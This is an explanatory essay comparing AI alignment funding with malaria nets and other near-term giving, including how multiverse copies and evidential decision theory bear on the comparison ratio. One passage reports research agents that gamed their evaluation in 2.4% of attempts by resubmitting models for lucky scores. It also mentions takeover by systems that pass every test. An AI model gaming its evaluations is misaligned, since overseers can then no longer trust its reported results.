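# Multiverse-wide considerations in choosing between alignment work and near-term altruistic causes

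## What is being compared, and what a multiverse adds

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problem areas by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do in each. People who want their giving to do as much good as possible use it to choose between problems as different as malaria, factory farming and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of them now think these comparisons are too narrow, because the universe may be infinite or one of many. If so, a choice on Earth might matter mainly through what it implies about people, copies or civilisations that nobody on Earth will ever meet.

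A donor has $5,000 to give. The money could buy malaria nets, which would be near-term giving, or help intended to benefit beings alive now or soon. Or it could fund alignment work, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and humanity intend, in the hope of averting a disaster that would affect everybody, including people not yet born. The donor compares the two without considering a multiverse and leans towards one. A friend then says that the multiverse changes the answer, because countless near-copies of the donor may be making the same choice, or because humanity may survive in some other branch of quantum reality whatever happens here. Whether the friend is right depends on what the donor was comparing.

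### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can look up how much good an extra dollar does in a field like AI alignment, so people usually break the quantity into three factors and estimate each one separately. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines importance (which it calls scale) as how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability (solvability) is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. A problem is more neglected the less money and work already go into it. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses neglectedness and tractability more loosely, as reasons to prefer one cause to another, all else equal.

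The precise versions are fractions. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* sets them out like this:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done ÷ extra dollar.

Invented numbers can illustrate the cancelling. Suppose that solving a problem would be worth 1 billion units of good, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 1% of it. Each percent solved is worth 10 million units, each 1% rise in spending solves 0.01% of the problem, and one extra dollar raises spending by 0.000001%. Multiplying these gives 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 0.1 units of good per dollar. Dividing the 10 million units gained from the doubling by its $100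 million cost gives the same answer.

The factors only make sense together. If someone defines "helping this one poor person, whom no charity has reached" as its own cause, spending on it is zero and its neglectedness is infinite, yet helping that person costs no less than helping their neighbour. A percentage increase on zero is undefined, so the cause's tractability is undefined too. *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that the definitions of solvability and neglectedness give neglectedness too much weight. Neglectedness is really a guess about diminishing returns, since early money takes the best opportunities and a crowded field probably has worse ones left. A donor who could estimate the effect of the next dollar directly would not need it.

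The comparison also depends on how broadly each cause is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to beat broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" simply because malaria is an especially promising part of it. A fair comparison therefore uses well-chosen work from both causes, rather than setting malaria nets against everything labelled AI safety, or one excellent alignment project against all foreign aid.

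### The comparison ratio

Call the result of that comparison R:

R = good done per dollar by alignment work ÷ good done per dollar by near-term giving

The next dollar does more good in alignment work than in near-term giving if R is above 1, and less if R is below 1. R can fall as donors fund the best opportunities in alignment work. It can also differ greatly between people who agree on the facts, because someone who counts the welfare of future generations equally with that of people alive today will consider preventing an AI catastrophe far more important than someone who counts only the living.

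Because R is a ratio, a consideration changes R only if it changes the two sides by different factors. If some fact about the cosmos made both alignment work and malaria nets a thousand times as valuable, the stakes would be higher but R would stay the same.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and then adds the scores. A gap of 4 points between two problems corresponds to an R of 100, which makes the organisation reasonably confident that the higher-scoring problem is the better one to work on. It treats a gap of 3 points or less, a factor of about 32 or less, as a close call. It also does not believe the factors of 10,000 that its own scores sometimes produce, since a scoring mistake is a more likely explanation. Doubling or tripling R shifts the gap by a point at most, so a multiverse argument would have to change R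 by much more than that to overturn a clear comparison, though it could tip a close one.

Not every funder wants one R for its whole budget. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, points out that using a shared unit for goods as different as saving children, sparing animals and protecting humanity's future usually leads to all-or-nothing allocations. His organisation instead divides its budget according to the weight it gives each underlying worldview. That is a reason to calculate R separately for each moral view, where the ratio is still usable.

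### Three things called a multiverse

Here, "multiverse" means everything that exists, provided that much of it is out of causal contact with us. Tegmark (2007) sorted the proposals into four levels in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*. Three kinds are enough for a donor's purposes: a very large space, quantum branches, and universes with different physical laws.

The simplest kind of multiverse is more of the same space. We can observe only a sphere with a radius of roughly 4 × 10^26 metres, because light has had only about 14 billion years to reach us. Space presumably continues beyond that. If it is infinite, with matter spread fairly evenly and starting conditions that vary randomly from region to region, then every possible arrangement of matter occurs repeatedly. Tegmark's crude estimate puts the nearest exact copy of any given person about 10^(10^29) metres away. *Intertwined Constraints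 in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that recent telescope data, taken together, show no significant curvature of space. This is consistent with an infinite universe but cannot establish one, because a finite space with a very slight curve would also look flat.

Quantum branches are something else. In quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible outcomes leads to a state that contains both. Textbooks usually add that the state then collapses to one of them. The many-worlds interpretation leaves the collapse out: both outcomes happen, each in its own branch, and for practical purposes the branches never affect each other again. If the state is

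a × (outcome A) + b × (outcome B), with |a|² + |b|² = 1,

then the two branches have weights |a|² and |b|². Branch weight is the share of the quantum state that a branch holds, and it plays the part of the branch's probability. Splitting does not create more of it. A branch of weight 0.5 that divides nine to one leaves successors of weight 0.45 and 0.05, which still add up to 0.5. Somebody who values outcomes in proportion to branch weight therefore does the same sums as somebody who believes in a single world and reads the weights as probabilities. Physicists disagree about whether the other branches exist: in the open online poll that Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, describe, 11.0% of 1,675 respondents chose many-worlds as the likeliest interpretation, against 35.7% for the collapse account (the respondents were not a random sample of the profession).

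Universes with other laws come in two versions. On many models of inflation, the theory that space stretched enormously in its first moments, the stretching never stops everywhere. It ends in separate bubbles, which may differ in their physical constants, particles or number of dimensions but share the same deepest equations. Tegmark's most expansive level includes every mathematical structure as a physically existing universe with its own fundamental equations. The bubbles are a serious but contested idea in cosmology. Among the same respondents, 19.9% explained our life-friendly constants by selection within a multiverse, and 26.0% called them brute facts. The claim about mathematical structures is closer to metaphysics.

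Several arguments about altruism need only the large space. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses "multiverse" broadly, counting far-apart regions of one space as separate universes because they cannot interact. But an argument about surviving in other branches needs a quantum multiverse or something very like it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

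A donor on Earth cannot cause anything to happen in a place that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some philosophers think the donor's choice can still matter there, because it is evidence about what similar agents choose. This is called acausal influence, a slightly misleading name because nothing travels from the donor to those agents.

The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The two players have the same memories and reason the same way, but they sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each wants the highest payoff for itself. The game is symmetric, and one player's payoffs are as follows.

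| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the player judges an act by what it causes. The player's choice has no effect on the copy, so the player uses the same probability q that the copy cooperates when evaluating either act. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so a player who follows CDT defects.

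In evidential decision theory (EDT), one evaluates an act by what one should expect, given that one does it. An exact copy in an identical room will presumably do whatever the player does, so the player should expect a payoff of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Cooperating is therefore the better choice under EDT.

The copy does not have to be perfect. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the other player cooperates given that this one does, and P(C | D) for the probability that the other cooperates given that this one defects. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3 × P(C | C) and defecting is worth 1 + 3 × P(C | D), so cooperation wins whenever

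P(C | C) − P(C | D) > 1/3.

The left-hand side measures the acausal influence of this choice. It is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the player's. If the other player is as likely to match cooperation as defection, the threshold is a two-in-three chance of a match. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and a weaker correlation is enough when there is more to gain from joint cooperation.

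Neither side has won this dispute. Defenders of CDT say that the player's choice doesn't affect what the copy does, and that the player gets 1 more by defecting either way. To them, cooperating in order to learn that the copy cooperates looks like managing the news. They compare it to a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Giving up smoking would then be good news about one's genes, but they say that getting this news would be a silly reason to give it up.

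Defenders of EDT can reply that a smoker who has noticed the craving already has the bad news, so the decision adds nothing, whereas here the two players share the decision itself. They also point out that pairs of copies who follow EDT get 3 each, while pairs who follow CDT get 1 each. The causalist answers that the EDT player was just lucky to face a cooperative opponent, and would have got 4 by defecting. The evidentialist replies that getting 4 was never possible against an exact copy.

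The two camps accept the same physical facts about the case, and no experiment could settle their disagreement. They differ over whether a rational agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot cause. Other theories complicate this split. Treutlein notes that functional decision theory (which, roughly, has an agent choose as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs) and some variants of CDT also recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

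The dilemma in the example arises because each copy wants the payoff for itself, which is not true of every altruist. Two copies who both want fewer malaria deaths, wherever those deaths occur, have no conflict of interest.

### How distant places could bear on the donor's choice

The friend who said that the multiverse changes the answer might have meant any of several arguments. Some depend on acausal influence, while others remain valid under causal decision theory (CDT). Many also assume universe-wide values, meaning that one cares about what happens everywhere, including in places one can never reach.

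- Near-copies of the donor elsewhere may face the same choice and make it the same way, so that one donation is evidence of a great many.
- Distant agents who reason like the donor but hold other values might be likelier to help the donor's values if the donor helps theirs, an idea that goes by the name of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).
- Humanity may survive in some quantum branches even if an AI catastrophe destroys it in this one.
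- Agents who cannot communicate might still make an exchange, each acting on a prediction of what the other does, which is what the term acausal trade refers to.
- Another civilisation might settle the regions of space that humanity would have used, if humanity never gets there.
- The donor, the people under the nets and the AI researchers might all be living in a computer simulation, whose future would depend on whoever runs it.

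## The ordinary case for alignment work against near-term giving

We need to estimate the ratio R for a single world before considering how multiverse arguments might change it. The near-term side is easier to estimate because charities have handed out malaria nets for many years and researchers have measured how many deaths the nets prevent.

### What it costs to save a life with nets

GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,500. This figure is an average over the grants for nets that it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation from 2022 to 2024. The estimates for its other top charities are lower, at $4,500 per life for cash payments that encourage vaccination, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

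A net costs only about $6 to deliver, so the price of a life may look surprisingly high. A worked example by GiveWell (2021) shows where the money goes. It uses a 2020 grant in Guinea, when the average was $4,500 per life:

- $4,500 pays for 1,001 nets, and people actually use about 795 of them.
- Each net in use covers 1.8 people on average, so 1,431 people have protection.
- Without nets, about 12 of those people would die each year from any cause. The nets prevent about 0.6 of these deaths a year.
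- The nets last 2.1 years, which brings the total to 1.3 deaths prevented.
- Other funders respond to the donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere. Allowing for this leaves 1.0 life saved.

The result leaves out the suffering that nets prevent in people who would have survived malaria, and any extra income that healthier children earn later.

It is also an average of past grants, which GiveWell (2021) rounds up to the nearest $500. The next donation may do less. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. Someone who donates after the first $1 million therefore pays more per life saved than the average.

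Estimates for actual grants vary too. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that $276 million of insecticide-treated nets (ITNs) for the Democratic Republic of the Congo will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Its best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates ranges from 5.4 to 20.8 times.

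GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* checked that nets work in that country by using differences in when campaigns reach each province. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality than children born just before it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out zero effect. But the result agrees with a systematic review of studies from several countries that GiveWell already had. The near-term half of R is probably right to within a factor of a few.

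### Counting only people alive now

Nobody has a record like this for alignment work, because nobody can count the AI takeovers that it has prevented. A made-up example at least shows what alignment work would have to achieve. Say that $1 billion of it cuts the chance of an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.99%. Then:

0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives saved

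$1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250 per expected life

At a round $5,000 per life, the same $1 billion spent on nets would save 200,000 lives, so R is 4. Alignment work breaks even if it also saves 200,000 lives in expectation, which requires reducing the risk by only 0.0025 percentage points. GiveWell's actual figures change these numbers slightly.

| Near-term option | Cost per life | R | Cut in risk at which R = 1 |
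|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, round figure | $5,000 | 4.0 | 0.0025 points |
| Nets, 2022–24 average | $5,500 | 4.4 | 0.0023 points |
| Nets, 2026 Congo grant | $4,100 | 3.3 | 0.0030 points |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 2.8 | 0.0036 points |

R depends far more on the 0.01-point cut in risk, which is simply assumed, than on the choice of near-term charity. If $1 billion cut the risk by 0.001 points, R would be 0.44 and nets would be the better choice. If it cut the risk by 0.1 points, R would be 44. Even if the R of 4.4 is taken at face value, 80,000 Hours would treat it as a close call.

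Nets also save mostly children under five, who probably have more years left than the average person alignment work might save. If a saved child can expect 60 more years and the average person alive today can expect 40, counting years instead of lives lowers R from 4.4 to 2.9.

Alignment work is also far more likely to achieve nothing. A billion dollars spent on nets will almost certainly save many people. In this example, a billion spent on alignment has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a takeover and otherwise saves nobody. This difference doesn't matter to a donor who maximises expected lives, but one who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone will give alignment work an R below 4.4, perhaps far below.

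### Cost-benefit analysis for the present generation

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on reducing their citizens' risk of death, on roads for example. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that preventing a catastrophe would easily pass the same test, even if future generations didn't matter.

They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. At least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, so an American has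 roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for more than half of that risk.

Putting a dollar value on this risk requires a value for a life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. At that value, a policy that cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $5,600 to each American, or $1.9 trillion to a country of 340 million.

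Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think the longtermist argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They say a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. One can object that many people who aren't longtermists would still think it especially terrible for one generation to end human history, and would pay extra to avoid it.

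Other economic models also support spending more on reducing AI risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is worthwhile even if only people alive today count. Stanford GSB (2026) puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this figure is for removing the risk completely. The paper concludes that underinvestment in alignment research is colossal, which follows only if the money can reduce the risk enough.

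A bigger problem with relying on these results, for the donor with $5,000, is that alignment work could easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a much worse use of the money than nets. A government that values a life at $10 million will approve a programme that saves lives at $1 million each, but nets save them at $5,500 each. The government's threshold is about 1,800 times the cost of saving a life with nets.

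### Recent evidence on the three factors

The stipulated 0.01 points stands in for a judgement about importance, neglectedness and tractability. The evidence on these from 2025 and 2026 is uneven.

Importance depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Ord's 10% estimate covers the next century, while the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Shulman and Thornley report all three figures, but acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with the wording of the questions. LeCun's estimate is at the bottom of the expert range, and *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as about 1%.

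These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and some count disasters that leave people alive, but they roughly show how much R could vary. The example's cut from 5% to 4.99% removes 1/500 of the risk. If $1 billion removes that fraction of the risk, whatever its size, then R is 8.8 for someone who puts the risk at 10%, 4.4 at 5% and 0.88 at 1%. Experts therefore disagree by enough to change which cause looks better, even to a donor who counts only the living.

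We have better evidence on how neglected nets are than on how neglected alignment is. In *All Categories Blogs*, GiveWell expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and aims to give at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it describes this as a one-off surge. This money will use up some of the best opportunities, and GiveWell expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time. If nets cost $8,000 per life saved, R would rise from 4.4 to 6.4 without any change in alignment work.

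Global spending on alignment is hard to total because much of the work happens inside AI companies, mixed in with their other research. Staff numbers are also becoming a poor guide to effort, since AI agents now do some of the research. Jones's comparison suggests that total spending is a small fraction of what cost-benefit analysis would justify.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of what those agents can do. Chen's team built research agents out of Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and asked them to fix ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method,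 trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at its scores on several tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

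The team then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

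In a test closer to what an AI company might want, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples.

This is progress on tractability, but only for failures we already know how to measure. A takeover might come from a system that behaves well on every available test. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model and hoping for a higher score by chance, and more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

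The work that agents can't do also limits how much the savings matter. If alignment needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and half the budget goes to problems that agents can solve, making that half free would only double what a dollar achieves, raising R from 4.4 to 8.8. The gain for a donor may be smaller, because AI companies have their own reasons to fix sycophancy and jailbreaks and will probably pay for that work anyway.

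### How short timelines make alignment a near-term cause

An AI takeover could harm people alive today, though people often contrast AI risk with near-term causes as if its victims would all live in the distant future. Who the victims would be depends on AI timelines, meaning how soon AI systems become powerful enough to take over. If that happens within ten years, nearly all of the people at risk are already alive. Shulman and Thornley expect only 6.45% of living Americans to die of other causes over the next decade. In that case, alignment work would also protect the children who sleep under the nets.

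For a donor who counts only people alive today, longer timelines weaken the case for alignment work. If half of those people would die of other causes before a takeover became possible, R falls from 4.4 to 2.2. The survivors would also be older, with fewer years left to lose.

Short timelines also make nets slightly less valuable, since a child saved from malaria might die in a takeover. A 10% chance of a takeover soon after the donation would reduce the value of nets by at most 10%, which would multiply R by at most 1.11.

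Short timelines raise the stakes for people alive today, but they may also reduce how much the next dollar can do, because research needs time to produce results. A grant that trains new alignment researchers, for example, may do nothing about a system that arrives in three years.

### Counting future people

The numbers become much larger for someone who cares equally about people who haven't been born. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a simple version of the calculation. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and this continues for a billion years, then the total is

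10^10 × 10^−2 × 10^9 = 10^17 lives,

or ten million times the number of people who would die in the catastrophe itself.

But humanity might not last a billion years, even if it survives AI. Let r be the risk of extinction in each later century. The expected number of later centuries that humanity gets through is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

If there are 10 billion lives per century and $1 billion still buys a 0.01-point cut, R becomes 4.4 × (8 billion + expected later lives) ÷ 8 billion.

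| Risk in each later century | Expected later centuries | Expected later lives | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | 26 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 billion | 54 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | 550 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 trillion | 55,000 |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 10^17 | 55 million |

Two donors who agree about nets, AI risk and the value of future people can therefore disagree about R by a factor of two million solely because they have different expectations about later centuries. A donor who thinks nothing is lost if potential people never exist can ignore the table and keep R at 4.4.

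The table also includes alignment work's effects on the future but only the immediate benefits of nets. Saving a child has long-run effects too, since the child may have descendants and healthier populations may grow richer. If each life saved by nets led to ten further lives, every R in the table would be divided by 11. The top two rows would fall to 2.4 and 4.9, while the bottom row would still be 5 million. The harder problem is that nobody knows whether these long-run effects are good overall. A donor who counts all future people may therefore doubt that the near-term half of R has a usable value at all.

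### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the larger numbers. One of his arguments is that people who think existential risk is very high should, on the face of it, be less impressed by the value of reducing it. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let the risk be r in every century, including this one. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ r. Removing this century's risk completely raises the chance of getting there by r, so the gain is

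r × (v ÷ r) = v.

The risk per century, r, cancels out, so eliminating all existential risk for the next hundred years is worth one century of human life whether r is 20% or 0.2%. A high risk means there is more danger to remove now, but also that humanity probably won't last long afterwards. A century of human life is still worth a great deal, but its value is nowhere near astronomical.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, the risk is high now because our technology has outrun our ability to control it, but it will fall sharply if we survive this period. Aligned AI might lower the risk by helping to prevent pandemics and wars, or humanity might spread to other planets so that no single disaster could kill everyone. A donor needn't be confident of this. If they assign a 1% chance to a later risk of 0.01% per century and a 99% chance to a later risk of 10%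 per century, R is about 600, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely low-risk case.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough, soon enough and for long enough. If the dangerous period lasts another ten centuries, with a 20% risk in each, humanity has only an 11% chance of reaching the safe period, which removes most of the gain. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk would have to be below one in two million per century. Settling other planets would protect against an asteroid, but much less clearly against a hostile AI.

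His other main objection is to the population figures. Calculations like the one above tend to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Yet birth rates have fallen below replacement in much of the world. If each generation were only three-quarters the size of the one before, all future generations together would come to just three times the present population:

0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3.

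R would then be about 18, even with no further risk of extinction. Defenders of the larger figures can reply that a trend a few decades old is weak evidence about the next thousand years, that groups with large families may become a larger share of the population, and that some future minds might be digital and have no ordinary birth rate. They don't need to think a huge population is likely, because the expected number of future people can be enormous even if the most probable number is modest.

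Whether a tiny chance of an enormous future should settle the matter depends on values as much as evidence. Thorstad's arguments reduce R by orders of magnitude, but they don't show that it is below 1. On these assumptions, a donor who accepts a permanent 20% risk per century still gets an R of 26. At that size, the 0.01-point figure matters again, because if the true figure were 0.0003 points, R would fall to 0.8.

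### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a cross-cause model that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model runs the calculation many times, each time drawing values for the uncertain inputs from set ranges. Projects to reduce existential risk can come out far ahead on average, but in most runs they change nothing. Their high average comes largely from rare runs in which a project succeeds and the future is very large.

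The inputs that matter most for these projects are therefore the chance that the project makes any difference, how far into the future one counts, how dangerous later centuries are and whether humanity spreads into space. The model also allows for projects that backfire. Alignment research might backfire by making AI systems more useful and speeding up the race to build them. If a project that changes the risk is half as likely to raise it as to lower it, and by the same amount, its expected benefit is a third of what it would be with no chance of backfiring. For a donor who counts only people alive now, R would fall from 4.4 to about 1.5.

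## Whether correlated choices elsewhere change which cause wins

These estimates of R count only what a donation causes on Earth. If the universe is large enough to contain many people very like the donor, under EDT the donor should also count what those people do, because the donor's choice is evidence about theirs. In the simplest case, the distant people share the donor's values and face the same choice between malaria nets and alignment work.

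The case matters only to a donor with universe-wide values, but these are common. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* notes, most versions of consequentialism treat distance as morally irrelevant, since suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, wherever they are. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, the older name for ECL.)

### Why the number of copies cancels

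Suppose an act does v units of good here, and N distant people could each do the same act with the same result. Let r be the amount by which the donor's choice raises the probability that each of them follows. This is the acausal influence, P(C | C) − P(C | D), from the prisoner's dilemma. Under EDT, the act is worth

v + rNv = v(1 + rN),

whereas under CDT it is worth just v.

On the earlier figures, $5,000 saves 4 expected lives through alignment work, at $1,250 each, or 0.91 through nets, at $5,500 each. If there are a million distant donors and r is 0.01, then 1 + rN is 10,001. Alignment work is now worth 40,004 lives and nets are worth 9,092. R is still 4.4, because the same factor appears above and below the line:

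R = v_A(1 + rN) ÷ v_N(1 + rN) = v_A ÷ v_N.

It doesn't matter what the distant donors would have done otherwise. Suppose each of them funds alignment work with probability p if the donor on Earth buys nets, and with probability p + r if the donor funds alignment work. In all other cases they buy nets. The expected advantage of funding alignment work is then

(v_A − v_N)(1 + rN),

and p has dropped out. As long as 1 + rN is positive, the cause that does more good without the copies also does more good with them.

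The friend who brought up near-copies may have counted them on only one side of the comparison. An R of about 44,000 is mistaken because it includes the copies for alignment work but not for nets. The copies do strengthen the case for giving to either cause over spending the money on a holiday, if the donor cares about strangers everywhere but enjoys only their own holidays.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

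Many donors will doubt that they should count the copies at all, since more philosophers accept CDT than EDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct should usually follow EDT anyway, because far more is at stake if EDT is correct.

Their main example has two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. The player can take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put ten doses in B if she expected the player to take only B, and has otherwise left it empty.

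Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life, because the contents of B are already fixed. Under EDT, taking only B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 lives, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives.

Now suppose the player has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights each theory's stakes by its credence. Without any copies, the case for taking only B is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and the case for taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The player should take both. But correlated players elsewhere increase only the EDT stakes. These need to grow by a factor of 11.25 for the two sides to balance, and 1,025 other players are enough even if r is only 0.01, because

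1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25.

With more players than that, taking only B is the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 lives in the future, and some of those people will presumably approach such problems similarly.

This calculation assumes that a life saved has the same value under both theories, which is more plausible here than in most disputes between theories. A moral theory that counts lives and one that forbids certain acts have no obvious common scale, but EDT and CDT both maximise expected value. They differ about which probabilities to use, so someone who moves from one to the other has no reason to change how much they value a life.

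A critic could say that the shared scale unfairly favors EDT. Similarly, if we compared average and total utilitarianism by making them agree about a world with one person, total utilitarianism would have higher stakes in every larger world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes gives CDT the higher stakes. In their example, a donor can win money for charity, but an evil twin makes the same choice in a game with prizes half as large and gives the winnings to an anti-charity that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT and $4,800 under EDT.

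It is less clear that anyone should hedge between decision theories at all. Suppose that before choosing a box, the player can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. On either theory, paying is a waste, since the player could keep the $5 and do what that theory recommends. Yet with ten lives at stake, refusing to pay seems reckless, which suggests that a sensible person takes their uncertainty about decision theory into account.

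But they would need a rule for doing so, and they should presumably be uncertain about that rule, about the rule for handling that uncertainty, and so on forever. MacAskill and colleagues admit they have no solution to this regress and assume somebody can find one.

### What the wager does to the choice of cause

Let c be the donor's credence in EDT. Weighting the two theories as above, the advantage of alignment work over nets is

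c(v_A − v_N)(1 + rN) + (1 − c)(v_A − v_N) = (v_A − v_N)(1 + crN).

With 1% credence in EDT and the million copies from before, the last bracket is 101, of which 100 comes from EDT. The wager has therefore made considerations about distant copies account for almost all of the donation's value. But the donor still gives to alignment work, because it was ahead on both theories. The wager determines which theory governs the decision, but it changes the choice of cause only if the two theories rank the causes differently.

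One can make the same kind of bet on things other than decision theory. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for the hypothesis that ECL should guide what we do. ECL is about agents with other values, but counting one's influence on distant copies also requires a large universe, a decision theory that accounts for correlations, and agents similar enough for the correlations to exist. A donor who doubts one of these assumptions can reason that their choice matters far more if that assumption is true.

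Suppose the donor assigns a 10% chance to a universe with a trillion relevant agents, a 1% chance to EDT being correct, and a 1% chance to r being 0.1, and treats these as independent. The chance that all three hold is one in 100,000. If they do, the factor 1 + rN is about 100 billion, so the copies multiply the expected value of the donation by about a million. This multiplier is the same for nets and alignment work, so R remains at 4.4.

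### Copies in different circumstances

The cancellation relies on every distant donor having the same two options. An exact copy in identical surroundings has mosquitoes and AI companies to worry about, but a looser match might live on a planet with advanced AI and no malaria, or the reverse. If N_A agents can follow the donor into alignment work and N_N can follow the donor into near-term giving, R is multiplied by

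(1 + r_A N_A) ÷ (1 + r_N N_N).

For example, if a million agents face a choice about alignment work but only 400,000 have a near-term option as good as nets, and r is 0.01 for both, R rises from 4.4 to 11. If the two numbers are swapped, R falls to 1.8 instead.

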